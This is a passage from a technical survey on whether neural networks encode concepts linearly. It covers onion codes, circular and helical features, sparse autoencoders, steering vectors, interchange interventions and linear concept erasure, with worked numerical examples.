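In the paper's toy version, each token's vector is 0.4 times as long as the one before. If the tokens are a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the sequence "aba" becomes (1, 0) + 0.4 · (0, 1) + 0.16 · (1, 0) = (1.16, 0.4). The first coordinate is larger, so the network outputs a and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0.16, 0.4), so it outputs b and subtracts (0, 0.4). That leaves (0.16, 0), so it outputs a. The later tokens can never outweigh the current one, because their lengths add up to less than 0.67 times its length.

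With three tokens, the two coordinates always add up to 1.56, so all eight possible sequences lie on one line. The difference between the coordinates gives the order of the sequences along that line.

| Sequence | aaa | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab | bba | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ − h₂ | 1.56 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −0.76 | −1.24 | −1.56 |

A single threshold at 0 identifies the first token. The second token alternates a, b, a, b along the line, so identifying it takes three thresholds, and the third token takes seven. A hyperplane can therefore separate a from b only for the first token. Unlike in the food-and-country case, the class means differ, so a linear score for the second token still has an AUC of 0.75.

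In the trained networks with 64 units, linear probes were 1% accurate, and a small neural network, a standard non-linear probe, was 4% accurate. These two results alone would have suggested that the sequence was absent. A probe built for the onion code reached 97% by decoding a token, subtracting it and moving on to the next. These scores appear to count whole sequences, so a probe that could read only the first token would still score close to zero.

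Csordás and colleagues tested whether the networks used this code by trying to change one token in the stored vector and checking whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. Their onion intervention subtracts the old token's vector and adds the new one's, both scaled for that position. For their linear intervention, they looked for a separate subspace for each position and copied its contents from a run on another sequence. In a second linear version, they looked for subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The table gives the share of attempts that worked.

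| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear, pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The onion intervention also worked on the large networks, which have linear subspaces for each position, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion code. The evidence that the small networks use one is stronger because both linear interventions failed on them. The scaling mattered too, since accuracy fell to 21% when the researchers held constant the parameters that control how the scale changes with position.

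The researchers suggest that the small networks had too few dimensions for a linear code, which would need about 300 directions, one for each combination of token and position. An onion code needs only 30. But their control experiment shows that this explanation is incomplete. They trained networks of the same size that didn't receive their outputs as inputs, and a linear probe recovered the sequence from the 64-unit networks 89% of the time. So 64 dimensions were enough for a mostly linear code. The feedback seems to matter at least as much, because it lets the network remove each token before reading the next.

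An onion code suits a memory that the network reads in a fixed order, because the network must remove the first four tokens to reach the fifth. Csordás and colleagues didn't look for onion codes in transformers. Language models rescale their activation vectors, but that wouldn't rule out an onion code, because rescaling preserves the relative sizes of the vectors in a sum.

### Days on a circle

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) reports that GPT-2 represents the days of the week in order around a circle, and does the same for the months and the years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B also has circles for days and months.

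To test whether models use these circles, the researchers asked them questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the point for one day to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all the questions. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. When they placed the point inside or outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do these sums with them, getting only 8 weekday and 10 month questions right.

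Each day on such a circle is linearly separable from the other six. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their scores along Monday's direction are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A threshold at 0.8 separates Monday from the rest. A line can also cut off any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend.

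If the days of the week lie in order on a circle, no line can separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days. The segment from Monday to Thursday crosses the one from Tuesday to Saturday, so the convex hulls of the two groups intersect. By Cover's formula, a line can separate 44 of the 128 possible groups from the remaining days. These are the runs of neighbouring days, plus the empty group and the whole week.

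When the days of the week lie on a circle, no single direction puts them in order, because the scores along any direction rise around one half of the circle and fall around the other. The step from one day to the next also changes direction around the circle. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.90. The circle therefore doesn't meet the stricter definition of linearity, in which the same change in a concept always adds the same vector, even though each day is still linearly separable from the others.

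These limits apply within the plane of the circle. A layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions. If the seven clusters also differ slightly in other directions, a hyperplane in the full space might well separate "Monday or Thursday" from the rest. Training a linear probe for that pair would be an easy way to check.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites the circles for days and months as evidence that some concepts need non-linear boundaries. For single days, this is wrong if all the points are the same distance from the centre, because a straight line can then separate any one day from the rest. It could be right if the distances vary, because a weak "Monday" near the centre would lie among the strong points of other days. But Engels and colleagues observe that the feature's strength has its own dimension, which makes the overall shape more like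 a cone. If a day at angle θ and strength r is at (r cos θ, r sin θ, r), and Monday's angle is 0, then the linear score r cos θ − 0.8r is positive for Monday and negative for every other day at any strength, so Monday is still linearly separable.

A feature that spans two dimensions could just be two unrelated features, such as latitude and longitude. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. They scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on approximate versions of these tests, and the circles for days, months and years all ranked in the top 28. They found few other groups they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

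### Helices and other curves

Numbers have a more elaborate shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation vector for each number a from 0 to 99 as a weighted combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers with a linear term and several pairs of cosine and sine terms. The linear term traces a straight line as the number increases, and each pair traces a circle that repeats every T numbers, with a different T for each pair. A line and one circle make a helix, so the paper calls the whole shape a generalized helix.

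Many yes-or-no concepts are linearly separable on this shape. The straight part separates numbers above 50 from those below, and the circle with T = 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. On the circle with T = 10, each last digit has its own point. The digits 3 and 8 are opposite each other there, so no line can separate the pair from the other digits. On the circle with T = 5, they share a point, so a hyperplane can separate them from the rest.

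The extra circles also make it easier to pick out a single number. With only the T = 100 circle, a number's score along its own direction is just 0.002 higher than its neighbours' scores. If all four circles have a radius of 1 and their scores are added, the next-highest scores belong to the numbers ten above and ten below, and are 0.19 lower. The curved arrangement could therefore help a linear output step select the right answer.

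To test whether the models use this shape, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's activation vector with one from a run on a different number, or with an approximation of that vector. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to the new sum. In GPT-J, at the best layer, the actual vector raised it by 8.34, the helix approximation by 7.21, and an approximation using the nine directions of greatest variation by 6.13. A polynomial approximation raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. But the nine directions did better than the helix on integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the vectors probably contain other structure too.

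How well a helix fits also depends on the range of values. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted one to a language model's count of the characters in a line of text. The helix explained 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. Removing its dimensions had little effect on where the model broke lines in the shorter range, despite the better fit, but did more harm on longer lines. A good fit therefore isn't evidence that a model uses a shape unless an intervention tests it.

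*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar count through Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model represents the character count as a position along a curve. Attention heads then twist the curve to estimate how much room is left in the line, and the model arranges its estimates at right angles, so that a flat boundary can separate the cases that need a new line from those that don't. The readout argument would predict such a hyperplane just before the decision, whatever the shape in earlier layers.

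Researchers often call such curves manifolds, meaning low-dimensional shapes that may bend. Bending can make a band linearly separable, just as adding a squared coordinate does. For example, if a count t lies on the curve (t, t²) instead of a straight line, the linear score 90t − t² − 2,000 is positive exactly when t is between 40 and 50. Bending the line is therefore useful in a network where single units must recognise particular ranges.

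### Olah's definition of linearity

Responding to the discovery of circles, Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in the company's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the original hypothesis had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Olah thinks only the second matters much. It means that when several features are present, their vectors add up, and when a feature is stronger, its vector gets longer without changing its meaning.

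A circle can meet both conditions. Each day has its own ray from the centre. A longer vector along the Monday ray means a stronger "Monday", and changing the angle moves to another day. Olah points out that probing for one fixed property still means looking for a direction. A single direction can pick out "Monday" but not "Monday or Thursday", because those two rays have other days between them.

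The food-and-country classifier and the onion code violate the second condition. In the simplified classifier, tripling a projection from 1 to 3 changes the answer for "country" from yes to no. In the toy onion code, multiplying a token's vector by 0.4 moves it to the next position in the sequence. Both are stronger counterexamples than the circles, although one is a puzzle and the other comes from small networks with a simple task. Lee and colleagues list onions, circles and spirals together as counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis. This is correct if the strong form requires one direction per feature, but the circles are not counterexamples under Olah's definition.

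Olah suggests treating a feature as multidimensional when its values are continuous. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that it represents the days of the week as a real circle instead of seven separate directions. Engels and colleagues tried something similar in Mistral 7B and found that the vectors for "very early on" a given day shifted towards the previous day, and those for "very late on" towards the next.

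Meeting Olah's conditions doesn't guarantee that a linear probe will work. Olah considered a third condition, that a linear function can approximately read the strength of each feature, but wasn't sure it belonged in the definition. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) gives crowded layers as an example of where a probe can fail even though the first two conditions hold, in line with the bound Garg and colleagues proved. It also warns that a concept can score low on some linear measures even when a layer represents it faithfully along a curve.

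A concept may also have more than one direction. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider how a network could distinguish a duck sitting on a capybara from a capybara sitting on a duck. Adding the two animals' vectors would give the same result for both scenes, so the network could first apply a matrix A to the vector of the animal underneath. "Duck" would then have the vector v on top and Av below. A search for feature vectors would find both, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A hyperplane perpendicular to v + Av could still detect a duck in either place, but the best vector for changing the network's behaviour might weight v and Av differently. The mechanism is hypothetical, though the way transformers copy information between tokens makes it plausible.

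### Directions among centroids

In *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2026) still treat concepts as directions, but hypothesize that they are directions among vectors called centroids rather than among activation vectors. Within each small region of a latent space, a ReLU network computes a linear function plus a constant, Jh + c, where h is the activation vector and J and c differ between regions. A region's centroid is the sum of the rows of its J. Each number in the centroid is the rate at which the sum of the network's outputs changes as one activation increases.

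Using centroids addresses the gap between what a network encodes and what it uses, because centroids depend on what the later layers do. To test this, Walker and colleagues coloured pictures of clothes, varied how closely colour matched the type of garment, and trained linear probes to detect colour. They report that probes on centroids were less prone to pick up colour when it was spurious, meaning that the network extracted it but did not use it for its output. In ResNet50, centroids for two kinds of texture also separated along different directions.

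Centroids don't make every concept linearly separable, however. In the magnitude code described earlier, a concept is present when w·h is about 2 or −2, and two ReLU units add up the size. The slope of the final output with respect to w·h is 1 at 2, 0 at 0.5 and −0.5, and −1 at −2, so the positives still lie on both sides of the negatives.

Walker and colleagues also offer a proof that a ReLU network can distinguish two groups of inputs as separate features only if a hyperplane separates them in some layer. The proof assumes that if the network treats the groups differently, one unit must be active for all of one group and none of the other. The ReLU solution to the XOR pattern is a counterexample to this assumption. Neither of its two units, u and v, separates the groups by itself, but the weighted sum u − 2v does, so a hyperplane still separates them, as the proof concludes.

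### What a sparse autoencoder can detect

The methods so far start from a concept that the analyst has chosen. A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labels. It is a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer under study, and researchers call its hidden units latents. Latent i computes

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ),

and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation vector h as a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of its latent. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active latents. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent and try to name what they have in common.

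Like any ReLU unit, a latent is active only in a half-space, so a single latent can match a concept perfectly only if the concept is linearly separable. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) adds that a group of latents is active together where their half-spaces overlap. For "country" in the simplified puzzle, one latent could be active above −2 and another below 2. The two would be active together only for the country texts, but an analyst who examined each latent separately would find nothing about countries.

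In a TopK autoencoder, only the k latents with the highest scores stay active, so whether a latent is active depends on the other latents' scores. The region where it is active is usually a set of patches inside a half-space.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this using clusters of points in a plane as concepts. They measured how well each latent matched a cluster by its F1 score. Standard ReLU autoencoders and a variant called JumpReLU, whose latents also have half-space regions, scored 1 on a linearly separable cluster but never more than about 0.5 on one that was not. A latent that is active for three equally common clusters when only one is wanted also scores 0.5. They then designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, whose latents respond to a point's distance from stored prototypes, and it scored 1 on both clusters.

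SpaDE also had the best-matching latents for parts of speech in a small transformer and for ten image classes in DINOv2. Hindupur and colleagues interpret the ReLU autoencoders' lower scores as a sign that some of these classes are less linearly separable. That doesn't follow, because sparse autoencoders are trained without labels, so a latent can match a class badly even when a hyperplane would separate that class from the others. A linear probe trained on the same labels would show whether the classes are linearly separable.

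An autoencoder tends to split a curved feature across many latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained autoencoders with 4, 8 and 24 latents on points around a circle. Each latent covered an arc, and adding latents shortened the arcs and slightly reduced the training loss. A large autoencoder might therefore keep dividing a common circular feature into smaller arcs, leaving too few latents to capture rare features.

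Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the same effect in Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of autoencoder. Ideally, a few latents would span the subspace that contains a curve and would all be active at every point on it. At the other extreme, each latent would cover its own stretch of the curve. The researchers found a mixture, which they call dilution, in which many latents, far more than the curve has dimensions, have overlapping ranges. On the curve for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and so became active at every tenth year, while others carried information about the decade.

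An analyst who looks at one of these latents sees a detector for, say, years ending in 7, but not the curve it belongs to. Changing the model's behaviour with a single latent (steering) also often works badly. On the circle of days, adding Tuesday's vector (0.62, 0.78) to Monday's (1, 0) gives (1.62, 0.78), which is halfway between the two days in angle but 1.8 times as far from the centre as any real day. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this may be why steering with single latents often fails. They also suggest that two autoencoders trained on the same layer can learn different latents because there are many ways to divide up a curve.

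To recover the whole curve, researchers must work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping latents whose vectors point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with others on curves for colours, days and temperature, taking three latents from each. Grouping by direction failed to recover the groups, but grouping by which latents are active together separated them clearly. The second method also found a curve that nobody had labelled, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers describe such grouping as a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing and blur the boundaries between groups.

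## Experiments that change or erase the encoding

To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers change the network's activations as it runs and watch its output. They may add a concept vector, copy part of an activation vector from a run on another input, or delete whatever a linear probe could read. Most of these methods assume that the concept lies along a direction or in a flat subspace. If researchers drop that assumption, copying experiments can make a network appear to follow an algorithm it doesn't follow.

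### Adding a concept vector

Steering replaces the activation vector h in one layer with h + λs, where s is a concept vector and λ sets the strength. The remaining layers then run as usual. In Contrastive Activation Addition, the method Braun studied, s comes from pairs of prompts in which one prompt shows a behaviour and the other doesn't. The vector s is the average difference between their activation vectors, which is also the difference between the two class means.

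Successful steering is direct evidence that later layers respond to a direction. Lee and colleagues cite the best-known case, in which researchers at Anthropic strengthened a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model began turning its answers towards the bridge. Other researchers have used steering to make a model's text more positive or less toxic.

According to Braun, earlier studies found that even when steering works on average, it often has no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others. Some behaviours hardly respond to steering at all, and a large λ can spoil the generated text.

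A non-linear encoding could produce this pattern. In the simplified food-and-country classifier, a projection close to zero means the text mentions a country. The table shows the effect of adding 2 to every projection.

| Projection before | Country? | Projection after | Country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | no | −1 | yes |
| −1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| 1 | yes | 3 | no |
| 3 | no | 5 | no |

The same step adds "country" to one text, removes it from another and leaves it unchanged in two others. The text that loses "country" also becomes one about food, because the sign of the projection encodes food.

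### Predicting when steering works

Braun looked for geometric signs of reliable steering in the language model Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. One sign was agreement among the training pairs, measured by the mean cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher agreement. Suppose three pairs have differences of (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0) and their mean cosine with it is 0.93. Differences of (2, 3), (2, 0) and (2, −3) have the same average, so they give the same steering vector, but their mean cosine is only 0.70.

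The other sign that a behaviour would be easier to steer was less overlap between its positives and negatives along the line through the two class means.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. This is plausible, but the correlations don't establish it, because a model that barely represents a behaviour would also have scattered differences and overlapping classes, whatever the shape of the encoding. Classes that overlap along the line between their means can also still be linearly separable. In the earlier example of a layer that outputs c + n and n, where c is the concept and n is noise, the class means differ by (1, 0). If the noise is large, the classes overlap heavily along that direction, but a hyperplane perpendicular to (1, −1) separates them perfectly. Adding (1, 0) is still the right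 edit, because it changes c from 0 to 1 and leaves n unchanged.

Braun also made steering vectors from seven types of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but performed about equally well, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type tended to be easy with the others. Reliability therefore seems to depend more on the behaviour than on the choice of prompts. Because vectors with different directions can work about equally well, successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction for a concept. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) cites a related result, that steering vectors aren't uniquely identifiable without a stated reference. One reason is that we can add to s any component that the later layers don't use without changing the effect of s on the output.

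### Swapping part of an activation vector

Other experiments test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm with named intermediate variables. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, illustrates this with the sums "17+25=" and "30+47=". Suppose the proposed algorithm adds the last digits, stores whether there is a carry, and then adds the tens. Only the first sum has a carry, so replacing its stored value with the second sum's would make the algorithm answer 32 instead of 42.

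An interchange intervention makes the corresponding change in the network. The researcher runs the network on a base input (17+25) and a source input (30+47), then copies the part of the source's activation vector that supposedly stores the carry into the base run. If the network then outputs 32, the swap counts as a success. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

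The researcher still has to decide which part to copy. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a method called distributed alignment search, which learns the answer:

1. Run the network on the base and source inputs and record both activation vectors.
2. Rotate both vectors with the same matrix.
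3. Replace some of the numbers in the rotated base vector with those from the rotated source vector.
4. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust the rotation so that they agree more often.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher chooses the layer and how many numbers to swap, and gradient descent finds the rotation.

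The paper illustrates this with a tiny network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1. Its two hidden units output

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and the network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) reaches that, with a total of 1.88.

We can test whether h₁ stores x₁ by using (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. If it does, copying h₁ from the source into the base should act like changing x₁ from 0 to 1, which makes the answer true. But the copied h₁ = 0.60 and the base's h₂ = 0.94 total only 1.54, so the network still answers "false". This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so the IIA is 15/16, or about 94%.

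The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives two coordinates that equal x₁ and x₂ exactly. If we swap the first coordinate and then restore the rotation, the hidden units become 0.60 and 1.28, and the network correctly outputs "true". All 16 swaps now succeed, so the IIA is 100%. Each input is stored along its own direction, which combines both hidden units.

A rotation can separate only variables whose directions are perpendicular. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows any invertible matrix instead, which can also separate directions that aren't perpendicular, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1).

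A linear map of this kind requires a variable to have its own linear subspace, but unlike a hyperplane, it allows the variable's values to have any arrangement inside that subspace. If "striped" forms an XOR pattern in a plane, copying the activation's coordinates in that plane from a striped animal to an unstriped one transfers the stripes, even though no line in the plane separates striped from unstriped animals. A high IIA with a linear map is therefore evidence that the network uses a linear subspace for the variable, but it doesn't by itself show that the concept is linearly separable.

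### Equality relations and stored words

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to a network that receives four objects, w, x, y and z, and answers whether (w = x) = (y = z). The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They compared three algorithms that solve the task. One computes both equalities before combining them, another computes only the left equality in advance, and the third stores only the identity of w. The table gives the IIA for a network with 16 units per layer and eight dimensions for each variable. Guessing would score about 50%.

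| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Left equality | 90% | 56% | 50% |
| Identity of first object | 52% | 53% | 51% |

These figures are the best of three runs on the training data. They suggest that the first layer computes both equalities and that later layers no longer keep them in separate linear subspaces. A search over groups of individual units reached only 60% for the first algorithm, so the rotation made a large difference.

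A perfect IIA doesn't always mean that a layer has computed the variable. The researchers also tested BERT, a language model, on sentence pairs that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The IIA reached 100% for a variable that recorded whether the first word implies the second. But a further rotation could split the variable's subspace into one part for each word's identity, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT had apparently stored both words side by side. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the test would succeed even if later layers worked out the relation. The same check failed in the equality network, with an IIA of 51%, which is better evidence that the network had computed equality itself.

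As a control, Geiger and colleagues tried the method on untrained networks. The IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. If a network has enough random structure, even a search limited to rotations can find some that is useful by chance.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation can be any invertible function. They call such a function an alignment map. Their theorem has five assumptions:

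- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text and digital images.
- No two inputs have the same activation vector in any layer.
- In every layer, there is some activation vector that makes the network choose each possible output outright.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly on ordinary inputs.

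Given these assumptions, for *any* algorithm that solves the task, there are alignment maps with an IIA of 100%. The network must solve the same task as the algorithm, a condition left out of the common summary that any network can match any algorithm. Since many algorithms can usually solve a given task, we can't determine from a perfect match which one the network uses.

The proof effectively builds a lookup table. Suppose we number the inputs and choose a map that sends the activation vector for input 1 to (1, 1), for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. Let the first coordinate stand for the algorithm's variable. That coordinate identifies the input, so it determines the variable's value, whatever the variable is.

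Suppose we copy the first coordinate from input 3 into the description of input 2. The result, (3, 2), doesn't describe any ordinary input, so we can choose which activation vector it stands for. We choose an unused vector for which the network gives the same output as the algorithm would after this swap. There are always enough unused vectors, because the inputs are countable and the vectors that lead to a given output are uncountable. Doing this for every swap produces a perfect score. That score comes from how we built the alignment map, and the network may never have computed the variable.

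The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights gives different inputs different activation vectors with probability 1. Some language models might be unable to produce certain tokens, which would violate the third assumption, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

### Results on trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. To see whether training could find one, Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as alignment maps.

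They first repeated the equality experiment. With linear maps, the IIA fell sharply by the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found. With a non-linear map, it was close to perfect in all three layers for both algorithms that use equalities. The drop therefore depended on the choice of map, although it had seemed to show where the network keeps its variables.

The non-linear maps also exceeded 80% on networks with random weights, which can't solve the task. The test inputs were new, so the maps hadn't simply memorised the training examples. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes a network that solves the task.

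For the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, the IIA stayed near 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could fit 1,000 training examples with an IIA above 99%, but it couldn't get above 55% on the full training set of 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues infer that the map was too small to represent the complicated function the theorem requires.

Another experiment is more informative because the right answer was known. The task was to decide whether x₃ = x₄ and at least one of the pairs x₁, x₂ and x₅, x₆ also matches. One can compute this in two ways:

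- *And-Or-And* checks "x₁ = x₂ and x₃ = x₄", checks "x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆", and answers "true" if either holds.
- *And-Or* checks "x₃ = x₄", checks "x₁ = x₂ or x₅ = x₆", and answers "true" if both hold.

Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the variables of And-Or-And in particular units of its second layer. Linear maps gave a perfect IIA for And-Or-And and about 75% for And-Or. In a network trained to store the variables of And-Or instead, they gave a perfect IIA for And-Or and about 65% for And-Or-And. So with linear maps, the right algorithm had the higher IIA both times. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared, and both algorithms seemed to fit both networks.

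### Predicting a name

Sutter and colleagues then turned to language models, using prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they tested has one variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Here the names so far are Juana, Kristi, Kristi, so the pattern is ABBA and the correct continuation is the first name, "Juana". An interchange intervention that switches the pattern should change the answer to "Kristi".

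One experiment used four Pythia models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters, and swapped half of the dimensions in a middle layer. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on all four models while the models' weights were still random.

For the largest model, they repeated the test at different stages of training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The most complex map, with eight layers, had nearly perfect IIA at every stage, so it couldn't be used to tell when the model learned the task. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only as training went on. The IIA of linear maps roughly followed the model's own accuracy and came close to 100% only at the end.

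These results involved new sentences, but the same names could appear in training and testing. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for the test, the results for the largest model changed:

| Map | Untrained, shared names | Trained, shared names | Untrained, new names | Trained, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | poor | nearly perfect | poor | fairly high |
| Non-linear | perfect | perfect | poor | perfect |

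The map had apparently learned how to handle particular names when fitted to the untrained model, whereas it worked for names in general when fitted to the trained one. Testing the map on new names could therefore distinguish the two models without requiring the map to be linear.

The results also varied somewhat across five copies of the model trained from different random starting weights. One copy never learned the task. Another learned it, but even the complex maps failed on it, possibly because the researchers hadn't tuned the maps' training enough. In some runs the IIA stayed low for thousands of steps and then suddenly jumped, so a failed search isn't strong evidence that no map exists.

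### The case for a restriction

We learn nothing about a particular network from a test that every network passes. This is the strongest methodological argument for linear maps, because it doesn't depend on vectors being convenient or hyperplanes being easy to understand. In these experiments, linear maps failed on untrained language models and on the wrong algorithm, while the more powerful maps often succeeded on both.

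The argument requires only *some* restriction, however. Swapping individual units without any rotation is an even stricter test, but its strictness isn't evidence that each concept has its own unit. In the 20-degree example, that test misses a variable that the network does store. Linear maps could miss a curved encoding in the same way. A stricter test is less likely to produce false matches but more likely to miss encodings, and its results don't show how many it misses.

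The experiment with a known answer has the same limitation. Sutter and colleagues built those networks to store the variables in separate units, which guaranteed that a linear map could find them. The result shows that linear maps can be used to identify the right algorithm when the encoding is linear. A fair test of the alternative would use networks built to store their variables in a known curved form.

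Linear maps can also give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map too may partly learn the task. They lean towards the linear representation hypothesis because linear maps closely match the model's progress, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally.

Pimentel, who supervised this work, was also the lead author of the 2020 paper that argued for using the most powerful probe available. Changing a network's activations was supposed to settle what probes couldn't, but it raises the same question about complexity. A powerful alignment map can show structure that isn't in the network, much as a powerful probe can.

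### Between linear and unrestricted maps

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition to locate variables in language models, describes one of several proposed compromises, an "orthogonal non-linear projection". This simplified non-linear map still lets activations interact but can represent fewer functions, which should reduce the risk of false matches. Researchers would still need to test it on untrained networks and on the wrong algorithms to find out whether it is restricted enough.

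Another option is to report results for a range of maps. If a one-layer map works on the trained model but the untrained model needs a map with more layers, as happened with the names, the difference is informative even though both models can reach 100%. Sutter and colleagues compare this with earlier proposals to plot a probe's accuracy against its complexity. They also mention control tasks, which other researchers have adapted to interventions. Neither approach determines how much complexity is too much, which is why Sutter and colleagues call the problem a dilemma.

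Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect the problem to an older one in philosophy. If we may map physical states to computational states however we like, almost any object can count as running almost any program. They argue that questions about which algorithm a system implements are most useful when tied to generalization and prediction. The test with new names follows this advice, but it may not be enough on its own, since the non-linear maps in the equality experiment worked on new inputs even in untrained networks. But those inputs came from the same distribution as the training data, while the new names were a harder test.

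They also point out that no variable in a pretrained large language model is known to have a non-linear realisation. The circles for days of the week aren't exceptions, because each lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate, and neither are the onion codes, which came from small recurrent networks. But few searches could have found such a variable, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

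*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* also requires a whole system of transformations to carry over to the network, including how they combine, so checking single interventions isn't enough. For example, if one change to the activations stands for turning an object by 20 degrees, making that change twice should stand for turning it by 40 degrees. A map that had only learned the right answer for each single change might fail this test.

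A more specific approach is to state the curved shape in advance. The interventions on onion codes did this with a formula for how a token's vector shrinks with its position. Such a formula has few adjustable parameters, so it cannot easily fit a structure that the network doesn't have, and an experiment can show that it is wrong. But researchers have to guess the shape before they can test it.

### Erasing what a linear probe can read

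Researchers can also try to remove a concept from a layer instead of changing its value. If the network's output gets worse, the network may have been using the concept. Erasure also has practical uses, such as stopping a classifier from relying on a person's gender.

Iterative null-space projection trains a linear probe and then removes its direction w from every activation vector:

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w.

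All points now have the same score along w, so the probe can no longer separate them. But another probe may still find the concept in a different direction. The method trains a new probe on the projected activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing.

LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues introduced with their theorem about equal means, removes a concept's linear encoding in one step. It gives every class the same mean while changing the activations as little as possible on average. Linear probes trained with the usual losses then do no better than a constant prediction.

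Iterative projection and LEACE have different effects on the layer that outputs c + n and n. In iterative projection, a linear probe first finds the direction (1, −1), along which the score is exactly c. Projecting it out leaves both units with the value n + c/2, which still contains some information about the concept. A second probe then finds the direction (1, 1), and projecting that out leaves nothing, so the noise n is deleted along with the concept. LEACE subtracts c (apart from a constant) from the first unit and leaves n intact in both. If later layers needed n, iterative projection would harm the network's output even if the network never used c.

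### What survives linear erasure

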